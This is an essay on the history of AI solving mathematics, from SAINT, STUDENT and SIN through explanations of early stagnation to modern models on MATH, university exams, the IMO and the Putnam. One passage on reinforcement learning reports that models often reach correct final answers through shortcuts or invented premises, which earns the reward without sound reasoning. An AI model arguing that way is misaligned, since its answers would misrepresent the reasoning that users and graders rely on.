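SAINT used three kinds of knowledge about calculus. The simplest was a table of standard forms, integrals whose answers it could look up immediately, such as the integral of xⁿ, which is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) unless n is −1. The second was a set of algorithm-like transformations, which are almost always a good idea when they apply, such as moving a constant outside the integral or splitting the integral of a sum into separate integrals. The third was a set of heuristic transformations, such as substituting a new variable or rewriting one trigonometric function in terms of another, which had a real chance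 of leading nowhere.

SAINT organised its work as a tree, with the original integral at the top and the simpler integrals derived from it below. Some branches were alternatives, so solving any one was enough (an OR), while others were parts of a whole, like the terms of a sum, and the program had to solve them all (an AND). SAINT applied the standard forms and the algorithm-like transformations as soon as it could. It put the remaining integrals on a list of those that needed a heuristic transformation, then picked one to work on next.

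SAINT started with the integral on its list that had the least depth, a rough estimate of difficulty that counts how many operations are nested inside one another. The variable x has depth 0, x² has depth 1, e^(x²) has depth 2 and x·e^(x²) has depth 3.

Slagle's own example was the integral

∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx.

This is not a standard form, and no algorithm-like transformation helps. The expression 1 − x² suggests the substitution y = arcsin x, because if x is sin y then 1 − x² is cos² y. The integral becomes

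∫ sin⁴ y / cos⁴ y dy.

SAINT found three ways to rewrite this: as tan⁴ y, as 1/cot⁴ y, or, with z = tan(y/2), as the much more complicated 32z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴). Solving any one of them would be enough. The first two have depth 2 and the third is deeper, so SAINT put the third off and never returned to it.

The program took tan⁴ y and substituted z = tan y, which gives

∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz.

Dividing the top by the bottom, an algorithm-like step, turns this into the integral of z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²). SAINT then had to integrate all three terms. The first two are standard forms, with the answers z³/3 and −z. The third was not in its table and went on the list.

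SAINT then switched to the remaining alternative, 1/cot⁴ y, which it rated as easier than 1/(1 + z²). By its measure, the first has depth 2 and the second has depth 3. It substituted z = cot y and got −1/(z⁴(1 + z²)), which is worse than what it had before. Moses's *Symbolic Integration* (1967) later gave the same expression, without the minus sign, as an example of an integral that SAINT could not do.

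The new expression was deeper than 1/(1 + z²), so the depth rule brought the program back. The substitution z = tan w reduced the remaining integral to ∫ dw, which is w. Undoing the substitutions, SAINT gave the answer

arcsin x + ⅓ tan³(arcsin x) − tan(arcsin x).

This is correct, though a student would probably go on to replace tan(arcsin x) by x/√(1 − x²).

### The test on MIT examinations

Slagle tried SAINT on 86 problems, 54 from final examinations in freshman calculus at MIT and 32 that he chose himself. The program solved all 32 of the problems he chose and 52 of the 54 MIT problems (96%). The MIT problems took an average of two minutes each and cost about $15 apiece in computer time, though Slagle expected the cost to fall.

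He also recorded how much searching the program did. Randall Davis (2019), in *Problem Solving Strategies and Methods*, lecture slides for an MIT course on AI, sets out the averages for the problems that SAINT solved:

| Average per solved problem | Slagle's 32 problems | 52 MIT problems | All 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals created | 6.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Subgoals that the solution did not use | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
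| Levels in the tree | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Most heuristic steps on any one path | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

On a typical MIT problem, SAINT created fewer than five subgoals and wasted less than one. The integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2), which involved three alternatives and a detour, was much harder than the usual exam problem. The average of 0.8 in the last row means that some of the MIT problems needed no heuristic step at all, only standard forms and transformations that a student can apply without thinking. Davis adds that on average only about one of SAINT's rules applied to a given expression, so there was seldom much to choose between.

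SAINT's success therefore came mostly from the calculus rules Slagle had built into it. It showed that freshman integration is close to routine for anyone who has the right rules. It was much weaker evidence that a machine could solve problems where many rules apply and most are useless.

Slagle's comparison with a freshman also excluded problems that need partial fractions, a standard technique for splitting a fraction into pieces that are easy to integrate. For example, 1/(x² − 1) becomes half of 1/(x − 1) minus half of 1/(x + 1). A student who had skipped that topic would lose marks for it, so it would be misleading to read 52 out of 54 on the selected questions as 96% on the examination.

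SAINT was also limited to integration. It could not handle other parts of a freshman calculus course, such as limits, rates of change, finding maxima and turning a description of a physical situation into a formula. Someone also had to type in each integral in a form it could process. In 1961 a machine could solve most of the integrals on an MIT freshman final, partial fractions aside, but that result does not support a broader claim about college mathematics.

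### STUDENT and the algebra word problem

SAINT needed a person to turn a question into a formula. Bobrow, another of Minsky's students, wrote STUDENT to do that for school algebra. The project began with a hand analysis of eighty word problems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report from MIT by Minsky, Shannon and colleagues. The finished program accepted a restricted form of English and answered in English, as Bobrow (1964) describes in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*.

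STUDENT treated words such as "plus", "times" and "percent" as arithmetic operators. It replaced some other words and phrases with fixed substitutes, so "twice" always became "2 times". It treated any other string of words that named something as a variable, like the x in an equation, regardless of what the words meant.

One of Bobrow's examples is about a man called Tom. The number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45 advertisements. How many customers does he get? STUDENT worked through the problem in stages:

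1. It made the fixed replacements, such as "2 times" for "twice".
2. It labelled the words it had in its dictionary. "Times", "square" and "percent" are operators, "he" is a pronoun and "what" marks a question.
3. It broke the text into simple sentences. The problem begins with "if", so STUDENT split it at the comma before the question word, and then split the first part at the comma before "and". This left two statements and a question.
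4. It read "is" as an equals sign and worked out the order of the operators from their assigned levels. If C is the number of customers Tom gets and A is the number of advertisements he runs, the statements become C = 2 × (0.2 × A)² and A = 45.
5. It solved the equations. Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162.

STUDENT needed no information about what a customer is to follow this procedure. It would have solved the problem in the same way if "customers" had been replaced with "elephants" throughout. But it treated two phrases that differed by a single word as different variables, even when they clearly meant the same thing.

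Bobrow gave the program several ways to proceed if it could not solve the equations. It could look for variables with similar names, treat them as the same and notify the user. In one sample problem, it had to find how long a jet takes to fly from New York to Los Angeles, given the distance and the jet's average speed. The problem does not include the equation "distance equals speed multiplied by time", so STUDENT retrieved it from a store of general facts. As a last resort, the program prompted the user for more information.

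Bobrow pointed out that "of" means multiplication in ".5 of the profit" but not in "Queen of England". He therefore treated "of" as "times" only when a fraction came directly before it.

Minsky recalled in 2011, in *Developing programs that could understand written questions*, that the program had no information about what a car, gasoline or even a mile was, but it was programmed to treat "per" as indicating a fraction. That was enough for it to work with miles per gallon, and for him to rate it at a ninth- or tenth-grade level.

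When Bobrow said that STUDENT understood English, he meant that it accepted sentences from a subset of English and answered questions based on the information in them. It could do this because textbook problems follow conventions. Each sentence usually contains one equation, and words such as "twice" and "sum" show what to do with the numbers. The leaking tank problem has no word that stands for "minus", so STUDENT could solve it only if somebody rephrased it or stored an equation for leaking tanks in advance.

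### SIN, SOLDIER and the origin of Macsyma

Joel Moses, also a student of Minsky's, thought SAINT was impressive but not powerful enough for practical use. In 1967, his program SIN (Symbolic INtegrator) solved all 86 of SAINT's problems, including two that SAINT had failed to solve. SIN solved those two with methods that SAINT did not have.

Moses had a different model in mind. Slagle had compared SAINT with freshmen, who try one thing after another. Moses wanted a program that behaved like an expert, who looks at an integral, sees what kind it is and goes straight to the right method. SIN worked in three stages, and put more effort into each:

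- The first stage was a single quick method that checks whether one part of the formula is, up to a constant, the derivative of another part. In x·e^(x²), for example, the derivative of x² is 2x, which is twice the factor in front, so the answer is ½e^(x²). This stage alone solved half of SAINT's problems.
- The second stage had eleven specialised methods. SIN looked for clues in the formula, such as a sine or a square root, to decide which one was likely to work. The method then checked that it really applied before it started.
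- The third stage held general methods that needed a lot of searching or analysis. Only two of the 86 problems got that far.

The most original method in the last stage was to guess the general form of the answer and then work out the coefficients. It relied on Joseph Liouville's nineteenth-century theory of what form an integral must take if it has a formula at all. The integral of (1 + 2x²)e^(x²), one of Moses's sample problems, is x·e^(x²). The integral of e^(x²) alone cannot be written with the usual functions, and SIN could establish that too. A program that only searches for an answer cannot do this, because failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

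SAINT had to do some of its searching because it lacked certain methods. To integrate cot⁴ x, it needed the substitution y = cot x, because y = tan x led to a fraction it could not integrate. SIN could integrate such fractions, using programs that Carl Engelman and his colleagues had written at the MITRE Corporation, so it did not have to search for a substitution that avoided them.

SIN was often more than a hundred times faster than SAINT and solved most of the problems in under a second. At SAINT's rate of about fifteen dollars for two minutes, a second would cost about 13 cents, so Slagle was right that the cost would fall. But Moses called the speed comparison "deceptive" because SIN ran as compiled code, which the computer executes directly, while SAINT ran through an interpreter, which translates each instruction as it goes. Under the best conditions for both, SIN would have been only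 about three times as fast. The larger improvement was in the range of problems SIN could solve. Moses described their difficulty as approaching that of the problems in the larger published tables of integrals.

He checked this against eleven fairly difficult integrals that the physicist Harold McIntosh had solved with a table. "After some prodding", SIN solved them all and exposed minor errors in McIntosh's answers.

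Moses also wrote SOLDIER, a program that used SIN to solve differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change. He gave it 76 problems from a textbook. It solved 67 cleanly, in an average of about five seconds each, and one of its solutions revealed a misprint in the book. Moses rated the program at the level of a good college sophomore, a year above the freshman level at which Slagle had rated SAINT. Like SAINT's rating, this applied to only one type of problem, in this case first-order equations, the simplest kind.

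Moses had intended SIN to be part of a larger system for doing algebra by computer. In 1968 he, Engelman and William Martin began building one at MIT, within a research programme called Project MAC. They named it Macsyma, for Project MAC's symbolic manipulator, and SIN became the basis of its integration program. Scientists and engineers could use Macsyma to simplify formulas, solve equations, differentiate and integrate, including in calculations that would have filled pages by hand.

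## Why did early success not lead to machines with general ability?

Researchers could improve these programs within the subjects they were built for, as Moses did when he wrote SIN to replace SAINT, but none of the programs became able to do much else. Most people in the field had noticed this by the mid-1970s. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and, in words quoted by Muehlhauser, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

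The usual explanations are that the number of possibilities grew too fast for programs to search them, that ordinary tasks need a lot of everyday knowledge, that forecasters generalised from easy cases, and that computers were too slow. More than one of these can be true.

### The combinatorial explosion

If a program has b options at each step and a solution takes d steps, there are bᵈ paths to try. This exponential growth in the number of paths is called the combinatorial explosion. With ten options, a six-step solution is one of a million paths and a nine-step solution is one of a billion, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. In general, a computer k times faster can search log k / log b steps further.

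Researchers understood early on that searching every possibility was impractical for complex problems. In his 1961 survey, Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and about 10¹²⁰ for chess. Even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, working in parallel at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to complete the chess search, so he did not expect better hardware alone to be enough. He thought programs would have to search less, by recognising which methods suit a problem, learning from earlier attempts and planning.

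Reducing the number of options helps far more than speed does. A program that can try a million paths gets six steps deep with ten options at each step, but almost twenty steps deep if good heuristics leave only two. The optimistic forecasts therefore depended on how good the heuristics would become, which nobody knew. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) recalls in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that in 1955 Newell called his own proposals for a chess program so complicated that it was impossible to predict whether they would work. In 1957 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

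SAINT's success at integration made it easy to overlook how quickly a search can grow. MIT course slides (2019) list 26 standard forms, 8 algorithm-like transformations and 10 heuristic ones in the program. They give seven as the greatest depth SAINT's search tree reached, and report that on average only one rule applied to an expression. With one option at each step, there is only one path, however long the solution. If all ten heuristic transformations had applied at every step, a search seven steps deep would have had ten million paths. Someone proving a theorem can often use any of dozens of earlier results at each step, and even with ten options per step, a thirty-step proof is one of 10³⁰ paths.

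Learned systems have not removed the combinatorial explosion, but they have made it look less like a permanent barrier. A language model trained on many solved problems can propose a few promising next steps, which leaves fewer options to search at each step. In 1961, Minsky hoped that learning would do roughly this. The explosion is still a good explanation of why programs with hand-written heuristics stalled.

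### Everyday knowledge

Minsky gave another reason in 2011, when he explained why research had seemed to go "backwards", from calculus to algebra to geometry and on to what small children can do. He said in Web of Stories' *AI programs 'devolving' from calculus to geometry* that a program needs to know more about the world, and more different things, for the subjects that people consider easier. People find those subjects easy because everyday life makes them familiar.

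SAINT needed only 44 forms and transformations, but nobody could write such a short list for what a child knows. Minsky's favourite example was that you can pull something with a string but not push it. In Web of Stories' *Why can't machines do things that babies can?*, he explains that a taut string cannot get longer, so the object has to follow or the string breaks, but a pushed string curls up. He knew of no program that understood this. In *'You can pull something with a string, but not push it'*, he also notes that people take an umbrella out in the rain because they don't like getting wet, but they don't take one swimming.

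His account works better as a ranking of subjects by how much a program must know about the world than as a chronology. Geometry fits even this ranking poorly, because Gelernter's program needed only a diagram and the rules of geometry. Algebra word problems fit much better, because STUDENT relied on a store of general facts.

This explanation was available in the early 1960s. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised a conference on machine translation in 1952, when progress was fast. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) called fully automatic translation "wholly utopian". He argued that translators use background knowledge, mostly without noticing, to work out what a sentence means. For example, the grammar of "slow neutrons and protons" does not show whether the protons are slow too, but an expert reader can usually tell. He thought computers could not conceivably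 have any counterpart to this knowledge. Shannon was more measured, writing in 1963 that first-rate translation would need at least "some primitive notion" of meaning, and that this might take some time and significant innovation.

The expert systems of the 1980s applied rules that specialists had supplied. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recounts that these systems often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had put into the program. The systems had plenty of knowledge about their narrow subjects, so this is good evidence that they failed for lack of everyday knowledge.

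Language models have weakened the stronger claim that computers cannot acquire such knowledge. They learn it from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to list the facts about strings and umbrellas. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, although she still saw common sense as a major obstacle. The best models have since answered nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, though not consistently. The difficulty of writing down everyday knowledge explains the failures of the 1970s and 1980s well, but it is a poor reason to doubt programs that learn.

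### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec made a more general claim, now called Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take intelligence tests like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, which had about a billion years to develop the senses and movement. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People see and walk without effort, so they do not notice how much work the brain is doing.

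Mitchell contrasts this with Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother. If Simon was right, researchers could leave perception aside and concentrate on reasoning, as they did in most of the early programs.

Others had noticed the pattern long before 1988. At the 1961 panel where Minsky offered his bets on the IBM 704, Shannon said that computers were good at long numerical calculations and unusually bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. In his 1962 argument about the small lizard, Good also relied on evolution to rank tasks by difficulty.

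Language models have also upset the expected order of difficulty. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. But chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, which is a large part of social interaction, before they could prove research-level theorems. They also often made mistakes in adding long numbers, even though arithmetic is in the lowlands.

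Which tasks are easy for a machine therefore depends on how it works. A program that follows written rules does well at tasks whose rules people can state, such as arithmetic, while a program that learns from examples does well where there are many examples, such as in conversation. The paradox accurately described rule-following programs. It may still hold for physical skills, because people write down far less about how to move than about how to reason.

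### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step towards solving the whole problem. Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with the term and Dreyfus with making the argument about AI. Two researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied in 1965 that, on that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

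In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the problem-solving power needed to fulfill their predictions about mathematics and music. In 1960 Gelernter pointed out that three years earlier most experts had not expected his program for school geometry to exist by then. He wrote that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. By 1965 Dreyfus described the prediction as totally discredited.

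Bar-Hillel saw how researchers in machine translation had made the same mistake. They had solved many problems in the first year and concluded that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems first, and the few that remained were much harder, so their early progress, though real, was a poor guide to how much work was left.

Some early researchers saw chess as the essence of intelligence. According to a recollection that Muehlhauser quotes, they expected to isolate great principles in chess and then apply them to other subjects. There was already evidence against this in the 1950s, since some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things and some brilliant people play chess badly.

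The fallacy explains why forecasters chose dates that were too early, but it has to be combined with one of the other explanations to show what held the machines back. A 1982 article in *Fortune* magazine made such a connection, saying that people who tried to take the next step after a simple success usually ran into "the prohibitive economics of the combinatorial explosion".

A first step can still lead further, even though it is a fallacy to assume that it will. Mitchell's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, which some people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that someone had called a step toward general intelligence. Deep Blue's special chips could only process chess moves, while GPT-3's successors wrote programs, held conversations and proved theorems. Anyone who had dismissed both claims as the same mistake would have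 been right about Deep Blue and wrong about GPT-3. Telling them apart required evidence of how each method performed on harder and more varied problems. Forecasters in 1957 also lacked that evidence for their programs.

### Computing power

Moravec argued that the computers were far too weak. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). AI laboratories had started with some of the largest computers in the world, but as funding tightened and research groups multiplied, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

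To estimate how much power a human mind would need, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

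On this estimate, AI researchers had a hundred-millionth of the power they needed. Its weakest assumption is that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says his estimate rose from about 10¹² operations a second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and then to 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS. The last increase came from scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons.

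If computers double in power every eighteen months, a hundredfold error in estimating the power needed shifts the predicted date by only about ten years. Moravec's dates depended more on how much he expected people to spend. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could provide the necessary power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to pay for an AI supercomputer, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030.

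This explanation came after Simon, Newell and Minsky had made their best-known forecasts, and it was unpopular at first. Other researchers saw the 1974 estimate as "horribly pessimistic". McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec found support in chess, where computer companies lent programmers their best machines because the game was prestigious. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS would have. Moravec noted that this was a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he gave no independent measurement of that share, so the match does little to test his estimate. EQP's proof about Robbins algebras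 is a simpler example of how much computing speed mattered. The program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and at 1 MIPS the same search would have taken nearly five years.

Faster computers alone could not have made the programs of the 1960s succeed, though. If a program has ten options at each step, a computer a hundred million times faster lets it search only eight steps further. Wang and Moses had also shown how much a better method could achieve. Weak hardware is a convincing explanation only if more computing power made a different kind of program possible.

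Moravec had evidence that faster computers changed how the best programs were made. At 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that automatic learning could tune them better than a programmer could. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way. Good ones in the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, while later ones, on computers ten times as fast, learned unusual typefaces from examples.

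The later history of neural networks mostly supports McCarthy's view that new ideas were missing. Mitchell notes that deep networks, which have many layers and learn from data, had existed since the 1970s but became dominant only after about 2010. She credits fast parallel chips, huge collections of data from the web and better training methods. A laboratory with a modern supercomputer in 1970 would have had no web to train a language model on, and would still have had to invent the training methods. However, the ideas that succeeded needed far more computing power than McCarthy had thought necessary.

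Moravec's estimate covered the computing power needed to run a mind, but not to train one. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and then copy the results into many smaller machines. Similarly, AI companies now train a language model once on very large computers and then run copies of it for millions of users.

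## When did AI match college students at mathematics?

Machines matched college students at routine calculus by the 1970s, at first-year university exams in early 2025 and, when given no time limit, at the hardest undergraduate competition in December 2025. The last two came about half a century after the first because the calculus programs needed a person to type in each formula, while exams and competitions are written in sentences and often ask for proofs. Each version of the claim has its own date, but Minsky is not known to have predicted a date for any of them, so there is no forecast to judge.

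### Routine calculus

SAINT and SIN could solve most freshman integrals in the 1960s, and from the 1970s Macsyma could also do most of the other routine manipulation in a calculus course. The 1970s date cannot be made more precise because it is based on the range of things Macsyma could do rather than on exam results.

### Problems stated in words

Bobrow's STUDENT read algebra problems in 1964, but only in restricted English. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a broader test, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. A model has to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares that answer with the correct one, ignoring the working.

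The MATH paper also includes a small test of university students on 20 of the problems. One who did not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, or 90%, and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. Each problem counts for five percentage points, so these scores are only rough guides to how such students would do. The best language model of the time solved about 7% of the benchmark.

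*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, a Google model trained on general text and then on technical writing. Minerva solved about half the problems in MATH, more than the reluctant student, when it could answer each problem many times and submit its most common answer. It did much worse on college material, solving nearly a third of more than two hundred undergraduate problems in physics, chemistry, economics and other sciences.

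GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of word problems in primary school mathematics, according to *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026). The reasoning models of 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, then solved nearly all of MATH. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) treats MATH as an elementary benchmark, too easy to measure further progress. These results indicate that AI passed a weak college student on such problems in 2022 and matched an outstanding one in about 2024.

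### What changed after SAINT

Slagle had to write every rule SAINT used, but a language model picks up methods from worked examples. It starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Ju and Dong argue that this training suits mathematics, because much of mathematics consists of producing the next sensible step in a calculation or proof. The model can also take questions in ordinary language, so nobody has to turn them into formulas first.

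Imitating text does not ensure that an answer is right, so developers added reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For Bobrow's problem about Tom's customers, whose answer is 162, the model writes many different solutions, a program checks which of them end in 162, and the training makes solutions like those more likely. Nobody has to read the working, so developers can repeat this with huge numbers of problems. But a solution can reach 162 by bad reasoning and still earn the reward. Gonzalez and colleagues note that advanced models often get correct final answers by shortcuts or from invented premises. This is a serious problem in a course on proofs, though it matters little on MATH.

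The 2024 models also spent much longer on each problem. They wrote out pages of working before they answered, and could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Longer reasoning still raises scores. Kelly and colleagues required sixteen correct answers in a row on simple mathematical and symbolic tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% when it reasoned at length and 55.1% when they set it to reason briefly. On tasks that depended on looking at a picture, reasoning briefly lowered its score by only three points.

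Proofs have no final number to compare, so researchers turned to formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Some of the systems that write formal proofs search a tree much as SAINT did. Each point in the tree is a list of what remains to be proved, and each branch is a step that might help. In these systems, unlike in SAINT, a trained model suggests the steps and Lean rejects any that are invalid. The results of these checks also serve as rewards for further training. SAINT had 44 standard forms and transformations, while Lean's main library held more than 250,000 theorems in December 2025, by Ju and Dong's count.

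### University examinations

*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025) offers the fairest comparison with ordinary students. The researchers used all eight first-year mathematics exams that a British university set in 2024–25, with 33 questions in total. In March 2025 they gave each question to the model behind ChatGPT, without lecture notes, and kept five answers to each. People copied the answers by hand into 40 scripts and mixed them with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers did not know about the AI scripts when they began marking.

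ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100, a low first-class mark, and the 128 students who sat all eight papers averaged 69.1. The difference is small enough to be chance. The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Examination | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 |
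| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 |

ChatGPT did worst on the integration paper. SAINT, the earliest college-level program, also did integration, but it could not have attempted this paper because the course covered the theory of integration, in which students prove that integrals exist and behave as expected. ChatGPT lost marks mainly because it relied on results that students do not meet until their third year. A marker is right to penalise that in a first-year examination, but it does not mean ChatGPT was unable to do the mathematics.

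Other mistakes were real. One question was whether the invertible 2 × 2 matrices with positive determinant and positive trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) form a subgroup, which requires that multiplying any two of them gives another of the same kind. They do not, because a rotation by 60 degrees has trace 1, but doing it twice gives a rotation by 120 degrees, which has trace −1. ChatGPT sometimes "proved" that the answer was yes, and sometimes said no but gave a counterexample that did not work.

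Walker and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because they used a simple prompt and no course materials. Their choice of model also lowered the score. Ju and Dong collected 100 problems from final examinations in 11 undergraduate subjects at Peking University and had human experts grade five models' answers. GPT-4 scored below 60 out of 100, while several of the reasoning models available by spring 2025 scored above 90. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 84.4 on 58 problems from the university's qualifying examinations for doctoral students. It did best in algebra and worst in geometry and topology.

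The Peking University tests had no student scores for comparison, and the models may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the tests make it unlikely that the British result was due to one particular syllabus. By March 2025, AI had reached the level of an average mathematics student on examinations, and the best models that spring were probably well above it.

### The Olympiad and the Putnam

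The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is for school pupils, but few college students could do well in it. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, and only about one in twelve wins a gold medal. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) cites an estimate that a gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

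AI went from scoring no points at the International Mathematical Olympiad to reaching the gold-medal standard in two years. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) recounts that no system could earn a single point in 2023. In 2024, two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, which met the silver-medal standard and was one point short of gold. They had some help, because they received the problems already written in Lean, a formal language for proofs, as *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) points out.

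In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read and answered the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 out of 42. The competition's coordinators certified the result as gold-medal standard, according to *Riemann-Bench* (2026). Five students got full marks that year. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as InternetUA reported in *Наздогнав людей* (2026). Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its model's solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

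Ordinary users soon had access to AI with similar ability. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), Bradford, a high school student in New York, describes a take-home test that could lead to a place on Canada's IMO team. For the first time, entrants needed a perfect score to advance, and the test was discontinued because of concern about cheating. He has seen little change in how students perform in supervised contests.

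The Putnam is the closest thing to a championship of undergraduate mathematics. Students attempt twelve problems, worth ten points each, in two three-hour sessions. The Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that 4,335 students from 488 institutions took part on 6 December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, according to an earlier version of the association's notice.

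Axiom Math entered its program AxiomProver unofficially on the day. The company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) explains that an official proctor handed over each set of problems after students had started on it. AxiomProver proved eight of the twelve problems in Lean by the end of the examination, and the other four over the following days. Eight complete solutions would be worth 80 points, an excellent score but well behind the best student. Even that score allows the program some extra time, because Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 185 minutes for problem A2, five minutes longer than students have for the whole first session.

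Other groups ran their systems on the same problems afterwards:

| System | Problems solved, of 12 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 12 | Lean; 8 within the examination |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | Lean; a general model, Claude, with proof-checking tools |
| LEAP | 12 | Lean; two runs |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | Lean |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | Rocq, another proof language, with tools |
| Aristotle | 9 | Lean; two runs |
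| Hilbert | 4 | Lean |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | Lean; up to 128 attempts, no feedback from the checker |

The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart and Lelarge, 2026), the Seed-Prover figure from *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), and most of the others from *LEAP* (2026). Gemini had to write a complete formal proof with no feedback on its errors, and a single faulty line is enough to fail, so its zero does not mean that it could not do the mathematics. Systems that could run the checker, read its error messages and try again did far better. *LEAP* gives total running times of 822 to 3,889 minutes for the three systems with perfect scores, while students have 360 minutes.

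Systems that write ordinary prose reached a similar level in the same months. *Riemann-Bench* credits DeepSeekMath-V2 with 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, though it worked on the problems after the competition, when solutions were public. Nous Research reported that Nomos 1, a much smaller model, scored 87 on the 2025 problems. According to VentureBeat, the company said that score would have placed second out of 3,988 in 2024. That comparison is flattering, since the top score was 90 in 2024 and 110 in 2025.

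The median Putnam score in 2024 was 2, so a machine that fully solves one problem beats the typical entrant, who is already a keener mathematician than most undergraduates. AxiomProver matched the best student in the country in December 2025, but only when allowed several days. It fell short within the competition's six hours.

PutnamBench is a collection of 672 problems from past Putnam competitions, translated into Lean. By January 2026 the best system had proved 668 of them at an average cost of $68, according to the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). DeepSeek R1, one of the reasoning models that did well on the Peking University examinations, had proved only one, so a model could evidently be good at university mathematics but very poor at writing it in Lean.

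### Written proofs

Most proofs that students write are for coursework, which requires less ingenuity than the Putnam but covers more subjects. Gonzalez and colleagues compiled 272 proof problems in ten subjects, at late undergraduate to early graduate level, and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' answers. A proof passed if it was complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation.

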